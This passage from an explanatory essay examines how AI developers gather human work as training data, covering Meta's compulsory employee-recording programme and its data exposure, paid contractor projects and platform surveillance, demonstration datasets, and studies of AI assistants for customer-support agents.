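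GitHub says it exempts organisations' accounts because they come under a data protection agreement, which the new terms leave in place. Treating them differently also makes sense because an employee's code usually belongs to the employer, so the employee can't license it to GitHub by leaving a setting on. Similarly, JetBrains says it requires an administrator's approval to prevent companies from leaking their code by accident.

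Bargaining power probably matters too, because a company with 5,000 Copilot users can take far more business elsewhere than an individual who objects can. Figma made a similar distinction when it left training off for its larger customers.

Paying for a tool doesn't always keep a user's data out of training. Under JetBrains' terms, users broadly either pay or share their data, but GitHub includes Copilot Pro and Pro+ subscribers in its training programme by default. Atlassian's paying Standard and Premium customers can't keep their metadata out at all.

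The exemptions affect whose judgement the models learn. JetBrains says AI tools struggle with complex professional software because they learn mostly from public code, yet the people it records by default are students, hobbyists and open-source developers. It has to ask companies for the data it most needs, which is presumably why it offers them free licences. GitHub fills the same gap with data from Microsoft's employees. Its Business and Enterprise customers get a model shaped by the habits of individual subscribers and Microsoft staff, without contributing any data of their own.

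Individual plans can also expose an employer's code. In its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, Washington State University tells staff not to use personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have switched off training and obtained written approval. GitHub says it excludes enterprise customers' repositories from training, whichever plan the programmer has. A shop that hires a freelancer to build its website is unlikely to be an enterprise customer or to have a policy like the university's, so whether GitHub trains Copilot on the shop's code depends on a setting in the freelancer's account.

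## Meta's recording of its own employees

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its US employees used their work computers, so that it could train AI agents on the recordings. It told them they couldn't opt out, whereas individual Copilot subscribers can switch training off. Two months later Meta suspended the programme because people throughout the company had been able to open some of the data.

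### Menus, shortcuts and 8,000 layoffs

An AI researcher at Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI, in an internal channel on 21 April, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. The researcher said that Meta's models still struggled with basic parts of using a computer, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

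Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. He also said safeguards protected "sensitive content", but did not say which content counted as sensitive.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave employees blunter answers. When one asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Others worried because the tool could observe Gmail, and Bosworth suggested they might avoid checking personal email on their work computers. Meta didn't install the tool in Europe, where the law is stricter.

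In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10 percent of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Bosworth had also just sent employees a memo saying he wanted agents to "primarily do the work" while people "direct, review and help them improve". The agents would learn from cases where an employee had felt the need to step in. Stone acknowledged that MCI data would be among the inputs.

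### Why Meta wanted its own staff

Meta argued that agents can't learn to use computers without "real examples of how people actually use them", as Stone put it. Such examples are scarce. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, said in 2024 that no pool of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere". He had an interest in saying so, because he was then running Scale AI, which produces training data. But OpenCUA's experience supports his claim, since that project had to recruit hundreds of people to record its tasks.

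Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a further reason at a staff meeting on 30 April. "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things," he said in leaked audio. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports his view that Meta's employees were much more intelligent, on average, than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. In remarks that Common Dreams quotes, he said he expected Meta's thousands of strong engineers to improve its models' coding faster than competitors without such a workforce could. He also assured employees that no human was watching what they did on their computers.

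Zuckerberg's argument fits badly with the announcement. A contractor can use a dropdown menu as well as a senior engineer can. The person's intelligence matters only if the model is also supposed to learn which option to choose. His coding example may have referred partly to tasks that Meta deliberately set its engineers, but he gave it while defending the recording programme.

### The employees' objections

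Many of the objections concerned personal information that the tool might record. Employees feared that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). One wrote that they had opened personal tax and medical information on their work computer, "as have many thousands of employees". Employees also asked how Meta would avoid capturing its users' personal information.

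Others objected to the purpose of the recording, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements. In a note that colleagues shared widely, an engineer wrote that taking training data from a person's screen without consent felt like an invasion of privacy and amounted to exploitation. This objection applies however well Meta stored the recordings.

On 12 May, about a week before the layoffs, employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers at several US offices. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the flyers read, "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" They advertised a petition demanding that Meta not collect "computer-use" data from employees to train AI. The text, which a user called zeroonetwothree posted online as *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, includes a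 complaint that employees had asked about privacy reviews but had not received any completed ones. Bosworth had told them that the project passed a review of "the usual kind". Both accounts may be accurate, since Meta could have completed a review without showing it to anyone who asked.

*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the petition had more than 1,500 signatures by early June. The number later passed 1,800. The signatories also warned that collecting the data could lead to breaches and "unauthorized disclosure".

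### More than 200 apps

Meta recorded more than the announcement suggested. On 29 May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that the tool collected data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and direct messages that people outside the United States sent to American colleagues. Meta notified employees abroad about this, but the notice gave them no way to keep a message out of the data other than not sending it.

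One employee used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse the tool's log files. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, anything people copied and pasted, and the times their computers slept and woke. MCI stored this information unencrypted. She thought Meta could use this much data to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Such a model would include which dropdown to click, what to select, where to paste the result and what to do next.

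Her post later disappeared. Dave Arnold, another Meta spokesman, called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about its claims or say whether Meta had removed it. Other employees repeated the analysis and got the same results, which makes her list of what the tool captured fairly credible. Her description of what a model could learn from that data is a prediction, and Meta's engineers might not have built such a model or even tried to.

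Arnold said Meta was interested in how people interact with computers, not in the content on their screens. Meta also told Ireland's data protection regulator that recording screen content was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". Both statements describe why Meta wanted the data, but the tool still captured screen content.

### Thirty minutes at a time

Meta made its first concessions on 2 June. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, according to *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026). Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, told employees that his team had heard their concerns about personal data, battery life and control over the recording. The team had also made the tool use less battery power. Some employees had complained that the tool used up their monthly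 home internet data within days.

Pausing the recorder helps an employee who knows she is about to open a medical form, though she has to remember to pause it again if the form takes 40 minutes. It doesn't help much with an unexpected message, and the colleague who sends it can't pause the recipient's recorder. The petition's organisers demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

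In an interview filmed in late June, Bosworth gave a technical reason for the concessions. He said the programme was collecting too many examples of the same thing, when a model needs variety. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports that this was why Meta expanded the opt-outs "a couple of weeks" after the launch. His account doesn't match Kasriel's memo, which came six weeks after the launch and responded to employees' complaints. Bosworth also described an "infinite pause", whereas the memo offered half an hour at a time. Perhaps employees could keep renewing it.

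### The data anyone at Meta could open

The breach the petitioners had warned about came within weeks. On 18 June, Meta discovered that unauthorised employees could access data from the programme. Kasriel said that engineers responded within four hours but that their first fix failed (reported in Ticong, 2026, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*).

On 22 June, Meta sent an internal security notice about employee data in 45,000 database tables. The tables included "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". Rollet and Dixit (2026), in *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes*, report that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most severe. Meta suspended the programme the same day. It said it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed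 any of the data.

Quartz (2026) lists tax and medical records among the exposed material, citing one employee. This probably overstates the evidence, because the employee had described what people open on their work computers, and Ticong notes that nobody has confirmed that the exposed tables contained such records.

Bosworth had earlier assured employees that the programme was "tightly controlled". He now told them that Meta had misconfigured the access controls and fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. In the filmed interview, he added that a researcher working with the data had mistakenly put a transformed copy in the wrong place, and that Meta didn't suspect foul play.

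The incident also casts doubt on one of Meta's safeguards. Meta had told employees that it "dissociated" the recordings from information identifying them, so it couldn't look up or delete an individual's data. But removing the name attached to a recording doesn't remove names that appear in it, such as those in a private conversation or a performance review. An employee couldn't have her recordings deleted, even though a colleague who read them might still have recognised her. OpenCUA's contributors, by contrast, could review a recording before uploading it.

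None of this shows that Meta broke its promise about performance assessments. The exposed tables contained performance data, but that isn't evidence that managers used the recordings to judge anyone.

### Whether the recordings trained a model

At a staff meeting on 2 July, Bosworth said a review of the incident had indicated that no employee data was included in AI training, Paul and Rozen reported for Reuters. He also said that if Meta restarted the programme, it would be opt-in, so employees who were comfortable could contribute to what he called a "great human survey" and it would not be an issue for the rest.

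The review concerned a security incident, so his statement may have referred only to the data in the exposed tables, or to everything the programme had collected. In September, Business Standard reported that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained a model on it. The programme was still suspended then, and no report of a restart had appeared by early December 2026. Meta has not said publicly what it will do with the recordings it already has.

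If Bosworth meant all of the data, then the employees who lost their jobs in May had not trained their replacements, because Meta had not used the recordings for training. Even if he meant only some of it, they are unlikely to have done so, since Meta began the layoffs only a month after it announced the recording. Zuckerberg told the same July meeting that agents had not progressed as quickly as he had expected. But Meta's plans made the employees' fear reasonable. Bosworth had written that agents would do most of the work, and his spokesman had confirmed that the recordings would help to train them.

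### Which option to choose

Suppose a manager at Meta is filling in a performance review. She reads two messages from a colleague about a late project, opens a dropdown list of ratings and chooses "meets expectations". A recording of this shows how to open the list, click on an option and save the form, which is the skill Meta named in its announcement. It also shows her judgement of an employee and the private messages that influenced it. The colleague who sent them may be in Dublin and may never have had the software installed.

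A model trained on many such recordings would mostly learn to operate software, because most actions in a working day are routine and look much the same whoever performs them. Decisions are rarer and harder to learn. As with the retoucher's edits, a recording of the manager's clicks doesn't include her reasons.

Unlike the other traces, MCI could capture the emails and chats in which people at Meta ask each other for things and explain what they want. Those messages contain much of the brief that Adobe's researchers had to have an AI model invent, so the most private part of the recording was also the most useful for learning judgement. Storing those conversations was a risk, and it brought very little benefit if Meta was interested only in menus and shortcuts. But they would have been among the most valuable things it collected if it wanted agents that could do an employee's job.

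### Whether a narrower recording would have been enough

Recording clicks and shortcuts without the text on the screen would be the simplest restriction, but it wouldn't work well. An agent told to set a meeting to "private" has to read the menu options, and a recording without the text would teach it only that someone had clicked the third option.

Staged tasks avoid this problem. Meta could have asked employees to spend an hour completing tasks from a list, using test accounts filled with invented names and messages. The recorder could then capture everything on the screen, and each recording would come with a clear instruction. OpenCUA's results suggest that an agent can learn a good deal about using menus from recordings of people who agreed to be recorded.

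Bosworth's remark about variety also favours a smaller collection. Suppose office software involves 500 routines, such as booking a room or filtering a spreadsheet, and each recording shows one of them at random. After $n$ recordings, the expected number of different routines in the collection is

$$500 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{n}\right)$$

With 2,500 recordings, the collection would include about 497 of them. Collecting ten times as many would add only the last three.

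The best technical argument for recording everybody, though, is that real routines aren't equally common. A routine that turns up once in 10,000 recordings has a 22 percent chance of appearing among 2,500 recordings and a 92 percent chance among 25,000. Constant recording also catches routines that nobody would think to list. But a company can ask someone to demonstrate a rare routine it knows about, and can search for the others with volunteers.

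Compulsory recording may also give a false picture of how people work. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who expected employees to move most of their real computer use to other devices. If they did, the recordings would miss some of the natural behaviour Meta wanted. Volunteers are not typical either, but they have less reason to hide what they do.

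Staged tasks would therefore have served the purpose Meta announced, but they would have served its larger ambition poorly. An invented task can show an agent how to file a bug report, but not how an engineer decides that a bug can wait until after the launch, or when she steps in to correct an agent. Meta would need records of real work to teach agents that judgement. An opt-in programme could supply them while giving Meta less access to private messages. Employees who agreed would still be contributing to agents that might take over parts of their jobs, and Meta has reported no plan to pay them extra for it.

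### Other employers

Microsoft and JetBrains have also used their employees' work this way, but their data came from programming, whereas MCI extended to email and chat. GitHub's recordings of internal volunteers are closer to what Bosworth proposed in July than to what Meta did in April.

An analysis by RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, described a wider pattern in which employers cut jobs, spend billions on AI tools and use their remaining employees to improve them. Workplace monitoring is much older. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that companies have used keystroke logs and screenshots to look for misconduct or activity unrelated to work. An employee who did her job well could hope to be of no interest under that kind of monitoring, whereas the recordings useful to Meta were those of people who were good at their jobs.

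## Professionals paid to record their work

Mark Zuckerberg preferred to record Meta's own staff because he thought they were more intelligent than the contractors he could hire. Other AI developers hire contractors, including former bankers, lawyers and doctors, to demonstrate their work or grade a model's attempts at it. A contract settles consent and pay for the person who signs it more clearly than a software default or an employer's order does. But some contractors also upload documents from earlier jobs, and the contract doesn't cover the former employers and clients those documents came from.

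### A financial model a week

In October 2025, OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers teaching its AI to build financial models, as El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*. The project, code-named Mercury, paid its contractors $150 an hour. They had worked at firms such as JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, and a few participants were still studying for MBAs.

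Applicants dealt with almost no people. A chatbot interviewed them for about 20 minutes, then they took a test on financial statements and another on modelling. Those who got in had to deliver one Excel model a week, for a deal such as a restructuring or a stock market listing. The contractor wrote a request in simple terms and built the model that answered it. A reviewer commented, and the contractor fixed any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

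The brief is known here because the person who did the work also wrote the request. But a banker who writes her own brief can leave out whatever makes real ones difficult, such as a client who changes his mind. El Chmouri describes junior bankers getting a steady stream of requests from their superiors to change slides, and then to revise those changes.

The contractors also had to follow the industry's formatting conventions, down to margin sizes and italics for percentages. An AI trained on their spreadsheets will learn these conventions along with the bankers' choice of assumptions.

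OpenAI wanted the AI to take over entry-level tasks at investment banks. Its contractors had early access to the AI, so they could see what they were helping to build. Some of them had already left banking, but the junior analysts whose work the AI might replace had no say in the contract.

### Rates and terms

OpenAI says outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts. Mercor is one company in this business, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026, its listings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor claimed to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. At that average, $2 million would cover about 23,000 hours of work a day, or about 2,900 people working eight hours each.

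Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer* advertisement offers $50 to $140 an hour for remote work and is open to people from any profession who have strong research skills. Its *AI Power User* advertisement offers independent contractors an hourly rate at first, and later pay based on their "throughput of quality work".

That change could affect what a model learns. Suppose a platform pays $150 for a spreadsheet that should take an hour. A contractor who spends two hours because she checks her assumptions earns $75 an hour, while one who finishes in 40 minutes earns $225. If the reviewer accepts both spreadsheets, the careful contractor has only lowered her hourly pay by checking. She will probably hurry next time, and the training data will increasingly show the quickest method that passes review.

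Much of the work is grading AI models' answers rather than demonstrating tasks. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who do this grading. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now grosses nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million. A freelancer quoted by gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, received $300 for a trial task that involved marking answers against rubrics (lists of scoring criteria). A lawyer who grades against a rubric uses her own skill, but someone else may have decided what counts as a good answer.

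### Files from an earlier job

Contractors can also supply work they originally did for other purposes. On 9 January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was asking contractors, partly through Handshake, for real work from their current and previous jobs. According to Hills, in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples*, each submission needed the finished work and the original request, such as instructions from a client or manager. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that the files could be documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images or code. OpenAI preferred tasks that had taken hours or days.

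These submissions include the original request, unlike Adobe's records of edits. But they leave out the steps between the request and the finished work, and they don't have to include the client's reaction.

For the wedding retoucher, this would mean uploading the couple's email about the faded family print together with the finished picture. She would agree and collect the fee. The couple wrote the email and appear in the picture, but they would have no contract and no share of the money, and they might never find out. If she had edited the picture for a studio, the studio might own the file and would be in the same position as the couple.

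OpenAI may have wanted the files mainly for testing models. Outlook Business says they were for training and evaluation, but the internal document it quotes mentions only measuring how well models perform. The difference matters little to a contractor's former client, since OpenAI has the client's file either way. It matters more for whose judgement counts, because if OpenAI marks a model's attempt against the file the contractor delivered, that file becomes the correct answer, as one student's edits did in photo retouching.

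### Who removes the secrets

OpenAI required the contractors to delete or disguise personal information, proprietary data and anything about unreleased products before uploading a file. It pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool, "Superstar Scrubbing", for help. Legal experts told Wired that this approach relied heavily on each contractor's judgement of what was confidential, and that scrubbing can miss information in the context, particularly in code and structured data.

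Even a careful contractor will let some details through. Suppose a spreadsheet contains 50 confidential details and she catches each with a probability of 99 percent. The chance that she catches all of them is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

so about four such files in ten would still contain at least one. If the scrubbing tool then caught nine-tenths of whatever she missed, the share would fall to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and the second assumes that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to hers. In practice they may well overlook the same things. A project's code name can look like an ordinary word, and someone in the trade could recognise a merger from its size and date after all the names have gone.

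Thorough scrubbing also makes the example less useful. A consultant may have chosen a cautious sales forecast because the client had just lost its biggest customer. If she deletes that fact, the forecast stays in the file without the reason for it.

The contractor earns money by uploading files, so she isn't a neutral judge of whether a file can be shared. Her former employer could check it, but she has little reason to ask because the employer might refuse. If she misjudges, she could face a claim over confidentiality or trade secrets. Outlook Business reports that it is unclear what audits or contractual safeguards OpenAI and Handshake use.

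A developer could instead buy the files from the company that owns them. Mercor now offers to turn businesses' expertise into "new revenue streams". A consultancy that sold its old projects would have agreed and been paid, but its clients would still have to give permission. The consultancy's staff would be in much the same position as Meta's staff, unless it shared the money with them.

### How Outlier watches its contractors

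Platforms may also record the contractors themselves to check on them. Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, pays freelancers by the task to write prompts and to rank or correct chatbots' answers. It has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025.

On 27 October 2026, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of individual workers. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main office in the European Union.

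The complaints concern tracking, identity checks and requests for personal data that Scale allegedly never answered. As many as 19 trackers follow people while they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole session, which would make it a detailed interaction trace, whatever Scale collected it for. According to the complaints, trackers also send information to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks people are working on.

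For the identity checks, workers send an identity document and a video of their face to a company called Persona. According to the complaints, Outlier repeats these checks without explanation.

Outlier also has a screen-monitoring tool, separate from the trackers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Scale's notice about it, dated August 2026. On some projects the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute, or roughly 480 in an eight-hour day, and it sometimes records video. The screenshots can show other browser tabs, notifications and information about other people. Scale normally deletes screenshots after seven days and video after 90. In severe cases, Scale may suspend an account or withhold payment based on a single screenshot.

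Scale rejected the complaints as unfounded and inaccurate. It said that it monitors contractors to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people correctly, and that contractors switch on the screen recorder themselves. It also said it doesn't sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

Scale has a good reason to check, since customers who pay for a physicist's reasoning don't want a chatbot's. Scale told The Register that contractors consent to its practices. But according to its own notice, it doesn't rely on consent for screen monitoring under European law and instead relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires weighing a company's needs against people's rights. Contractors may refuse the monitoring and stay on the platform, but they can't work on projects that require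 it.

The monitoring might also change how people work. A contractor who could lose her pay over one picture may avoid opening a reference site or a half-finished note, even if she would use either in her normal job.

### The Mercor breach

In April 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach that might have exposed company and user data. The attackers had targeted LiteLLM, a piece of outside software, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). At least seven class-action lawsuits followed within weeks. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* lists what the suits say was exposed, including recorded job interviews, screenshots of contractors' computers and facial data, which can't be replaced like a leaked password. *Mercor Data Breach*, the law firm Hausfeld's account of its own claim, cites reports that the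 attackers took about 3 terabytes of video and identity-verification data.

The plaintiffs also object to Mercor's ordinary business practices. They allege that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI, and trained clients' models on material that may belong to other people. The Jerusalem Post reports that Mercor denies wrongdoing.

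### Demonstrations that last 20 seconds

A developer can avoid using former clients' documents by having people invent tasks to record. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for *CUA-Suite* with 87 open-source programs, including the LibreOffice office suite and the 3D-modelling program Blender. They collected about 55 hours of screen video covering some 10,000 tasks, with a log of every click, drag, scroll and keystroke. The programs' licences allowed them to publish the recordings. Unlike OpenCUA, CUA-Suite also keeps the full path of the mouse pointer.

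The tasks took about 20 seconds each on average (55 hours divided by 10,000), compared with the hours or days that OpenAI wanted from past work. Nayak and colleagues asked for tasks that people would do in a real job, and some were fairly complex, such as adding subtitles to a video. But someone who can rename a folder in 20 seconds would need far longer to decide what a budget should contain.

Nayak and colleagues call the people they recorded experts. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues built another dataset from the same demonstrations. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), they say that they worked with a data-labelling company and asked trained annotators for "everyday" tasks. The annotators may know Blender well without ever having designed anything for a client.

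The method works very well for teaching an agent to find its way around a program. Annotators marked every visible button, menu and piece of text in 56,000 screenshots. Feizi and colleagues then used 700,000 instructions drawn from those labels to train models to find the right item on the screen. The models matched or beat the best earlier ones of their size on five benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the training data used in previous work. Being able to plan the recordings and check the labels clearly helped.

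### Volunteers who decide what to keep

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can record natural work and still give people a real say. The researchers recorded more than 500 hours of ordinary computer use, mostly by university students, taking a screenshot every second. They wanted to test whether an assistant could predict when someone would turn to AI for help and what the person would ask.

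An AI model first looked for sensitive material in the screenshots. The volunteers then reviewed their recordings and made the final decision on what to keep, and a set of fixed rules caught some of what remained. Volunteers could therefore remove a private conversation after seeing it in the recording, which Meta's employees could not do. The other person in the conversation still had to rely on the volunteer to remove it.

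Tang and colleagues also compared the timing of real and artificial behaviour. They took the moments at which students might have turned to an AI assistant and had a language model decide, for each one, whether to do so. If the gaps between uses of the assistant have an average length $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, their "burstiness" is

$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

Perfectly regular use scores −1, and use at random moments scores about 0. The students scored 0.787, so the standard deviation of the gaps between their questions was about 8.4 times the average gap. They asked several questions in quick succession and then none for a long time. The language model's choices scored 0.166, a ratio of 1.4. In the prediction tests, training on real data worked substantially better than training on synthetic data.

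This is evidence against machine-generated behaviour. The study didn't test tasks staged by people, who may behave more naturally. But a person recording one short task after another has no reason to get stuck, take a break and come back with questions, so staged recordings probably also miss much of this pattern.

### Working without a client

These collections differ in how close they come to real professional work:

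| Collection | Who set the task | Did anyone need the result? | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mercury | The contractor | No | One financial model a week |
| Uploaded past work | A client or manager | Yes | Hours or days of work |
| CUA-Suite | The annotator | No | About 20 seconds |
| ProAgentBench | Mostly the students, presumably | Sometimes | Part of a working session |

The people available for hourly work are not a random sample of their profession. An analyst on a live deal may work more than 80 hours a week and has little time to build spreadsheets for OpenAI, so the project gets people who have left banking and students who may not have entered it. They aren't necessarily worse at the job, since a former banker may have years of experience and no longer has a boss to please. But her knowledge of current practice will become outdated, and the senior people who used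 to overrule her are probably missing from the project.

A reviewer also judges work differently from a client. Suppose two contractors value the same company, one assuming that sales will grow by 3 percent a year and the other by 6 percent. Both spreadsheets add up and follow the formatting rules. In a real sale, a buyer would question the higher figure, and after two years everyone would know how sales had gone. In a staged exercise, the reviewer has to decide whether 6 percent looks plausible, and nobody finds out whether it was right, so an AI trained on the accepted spreadsheets learns what convinces reviewers.

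Staged work is good enough for many tasks. A balance sheet that doesn't balance is wrong whoever commissioned it, and a reviewer can send it back before a developer trains a model on it. Developers can also request rare tasks and have mistakes corrected, with the agreement of everyone involved. Staged work is weakest where the right answer depends on what a particular client needs.

Uploaded past work includes that client, but it is also biased, because contractors choose what to submit. They are likely to pick jobs that went well, so the training data would include few of the drafts that clients rejected.

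Asking the client would solve part of this. When a couple books the retoucher, she could ask permission to submit their request and one finished picture later, and offer them a share of the fee. The couple could add a sentence about whether they liked the result. A developer would then have a real client's request, the client's opinion of the result and permission from everyone in the example, but would pay more per example. Couples who were unhappy with their pictures would probably be the least willing to take part.

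## Customer support and pay for copied skill

Contractors who record their work for an AI developer know how much they are paid for the recordings. Customer support agents produce similar material all day, because companies have long recorded their conversations for quality checks, but they get only their usual pay. At one software company, an assistant trained on such conversations made the weakest agents much more productive but had almost no effect on the productivity of the best agents, who had supplied many of the examples.

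### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms. The figures here come from the final version, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered American business owners' technical questions by chat. A chat took about 40 minutes, mostly spent working out what was wrong.

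The assistant's developer built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on the agents' past conversations, labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to conversations by top performers. The developer hoped the model would pick up habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer.

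Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not give the weights. A common way to do this is to multiply each term of the imitation formula by a weight $w_i$:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If the best fifth of agents write a fifth of the replies, and each of their replies has a weight of 3 while every other reply has a weight of 1, their replies make up 43 percent of the total weight (0.6 out of 1.4). The developer also trained the model to prefer replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right documents, so the assistant learned both the agents' and the developer's ideas of a good reply.

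Only the agent saw the suggestions, and she could edit or ignore them. Agents followed 38 percent on average.

The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It had a limited budget and only two people to run training, so members of the same team got access at different times. That let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with similar colleagues who didn't. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small pilot with random assignment gave similar results.

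### Large gains for novices

| Agents | Extra issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | 0.30 (15.2%) |
| Least skilled fifth | 0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | 0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

New agents also improved faster. With the assistant, they did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

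The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the AI's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

Customers benefited mainly from shorter chats, which took 8.5 percent less time. The share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance, and average satisfaction did not change.

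Customers' messages became friendlier, rising by 0.18, or half a standard deviation, on a scale from −1 for hostile to 1 for friendly. Requests to speak to a manager, which came up in about 6 percent of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the share who left fell by about 10 percentage points from 25 percent. The evidence on turnover is weaker because managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay.

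### Did the skill come from the best agents?

To look for signs that the assistant had passed on the best agents' skill, the researchers scored how similar agents' messages were in meaning and style, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The similarity between the best and worst agents' messages was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. This is a fairly large change, since a top agent's own messages from before and after she got the assistant scored only about 0.67. The weaker agents' writing changed more, which fits the idea that they were moving towards the best.

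But agents who take suggestions from the same model will write more alike, no matter whose work the model learned from. Customers' questions may also have changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

The assistant sometimes crashed, which provided a better test of whether agents had learned from its suggestions or merely copied them. During outages, they finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they had ever used it. Agents were barely faster in an outage after one month with the assistant but clearly faster after three. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement.

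These estimates are noisy because outages were rare. They are also suspiciously large, since agents were only 10 to 15 percent faster when the assistant was working. Perhaps the chats during outages happened to be easier. Still, the pattern suggests that agents learned something lasting.

It doesn't show whom the agents learned from. Their English improved, especially in the Philippines, but GPT-3 could already write fluent English. The assistant also linked to the company's documents. It saved the most time, 14 percent, on moderately rare problems, compared with about 10 percent on the most common ones. An agent who has never seen a problem can learn from any colleague who has, not only from a top performer.

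The evidence lacks a comparison with a second assistant trained on the same chats without the extra weight for top performers. If novices improved just as much with that assistant, that would strengthen the case for paying everyone whose chats were used, rather than just the top performers.

Large gains for novices do not, by themselves, show that an assistant has copied the best agents. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, with 5,940 support agents who had all been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a random half of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. The assistant had learned from service chats, order details and customer information, and the paper's description of its training does not mention giving extra weight to the best agents.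 Weaker agents gained the most in this experiment too.

On average, access to Alibaba's assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9 percent and raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points out of five. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the agents with the highest ratings beforehand, ratings fell and more customers came back, possibly because those who used the assistant spent longer away in other chats and were slower to return. These agents were the best of a fairly new group, so the result may not apply to veterans.

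### The stars' side of the bargain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a support agent now produces training data for the AI as well as help for her customers. That data makes top performers more valuable to the company, but their pay did not obviously reflect this. Agents generally earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated the bonuses at 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. The researchers had no data on individual pay, but none of the targets they describe rewards an agent for supplying good examples.

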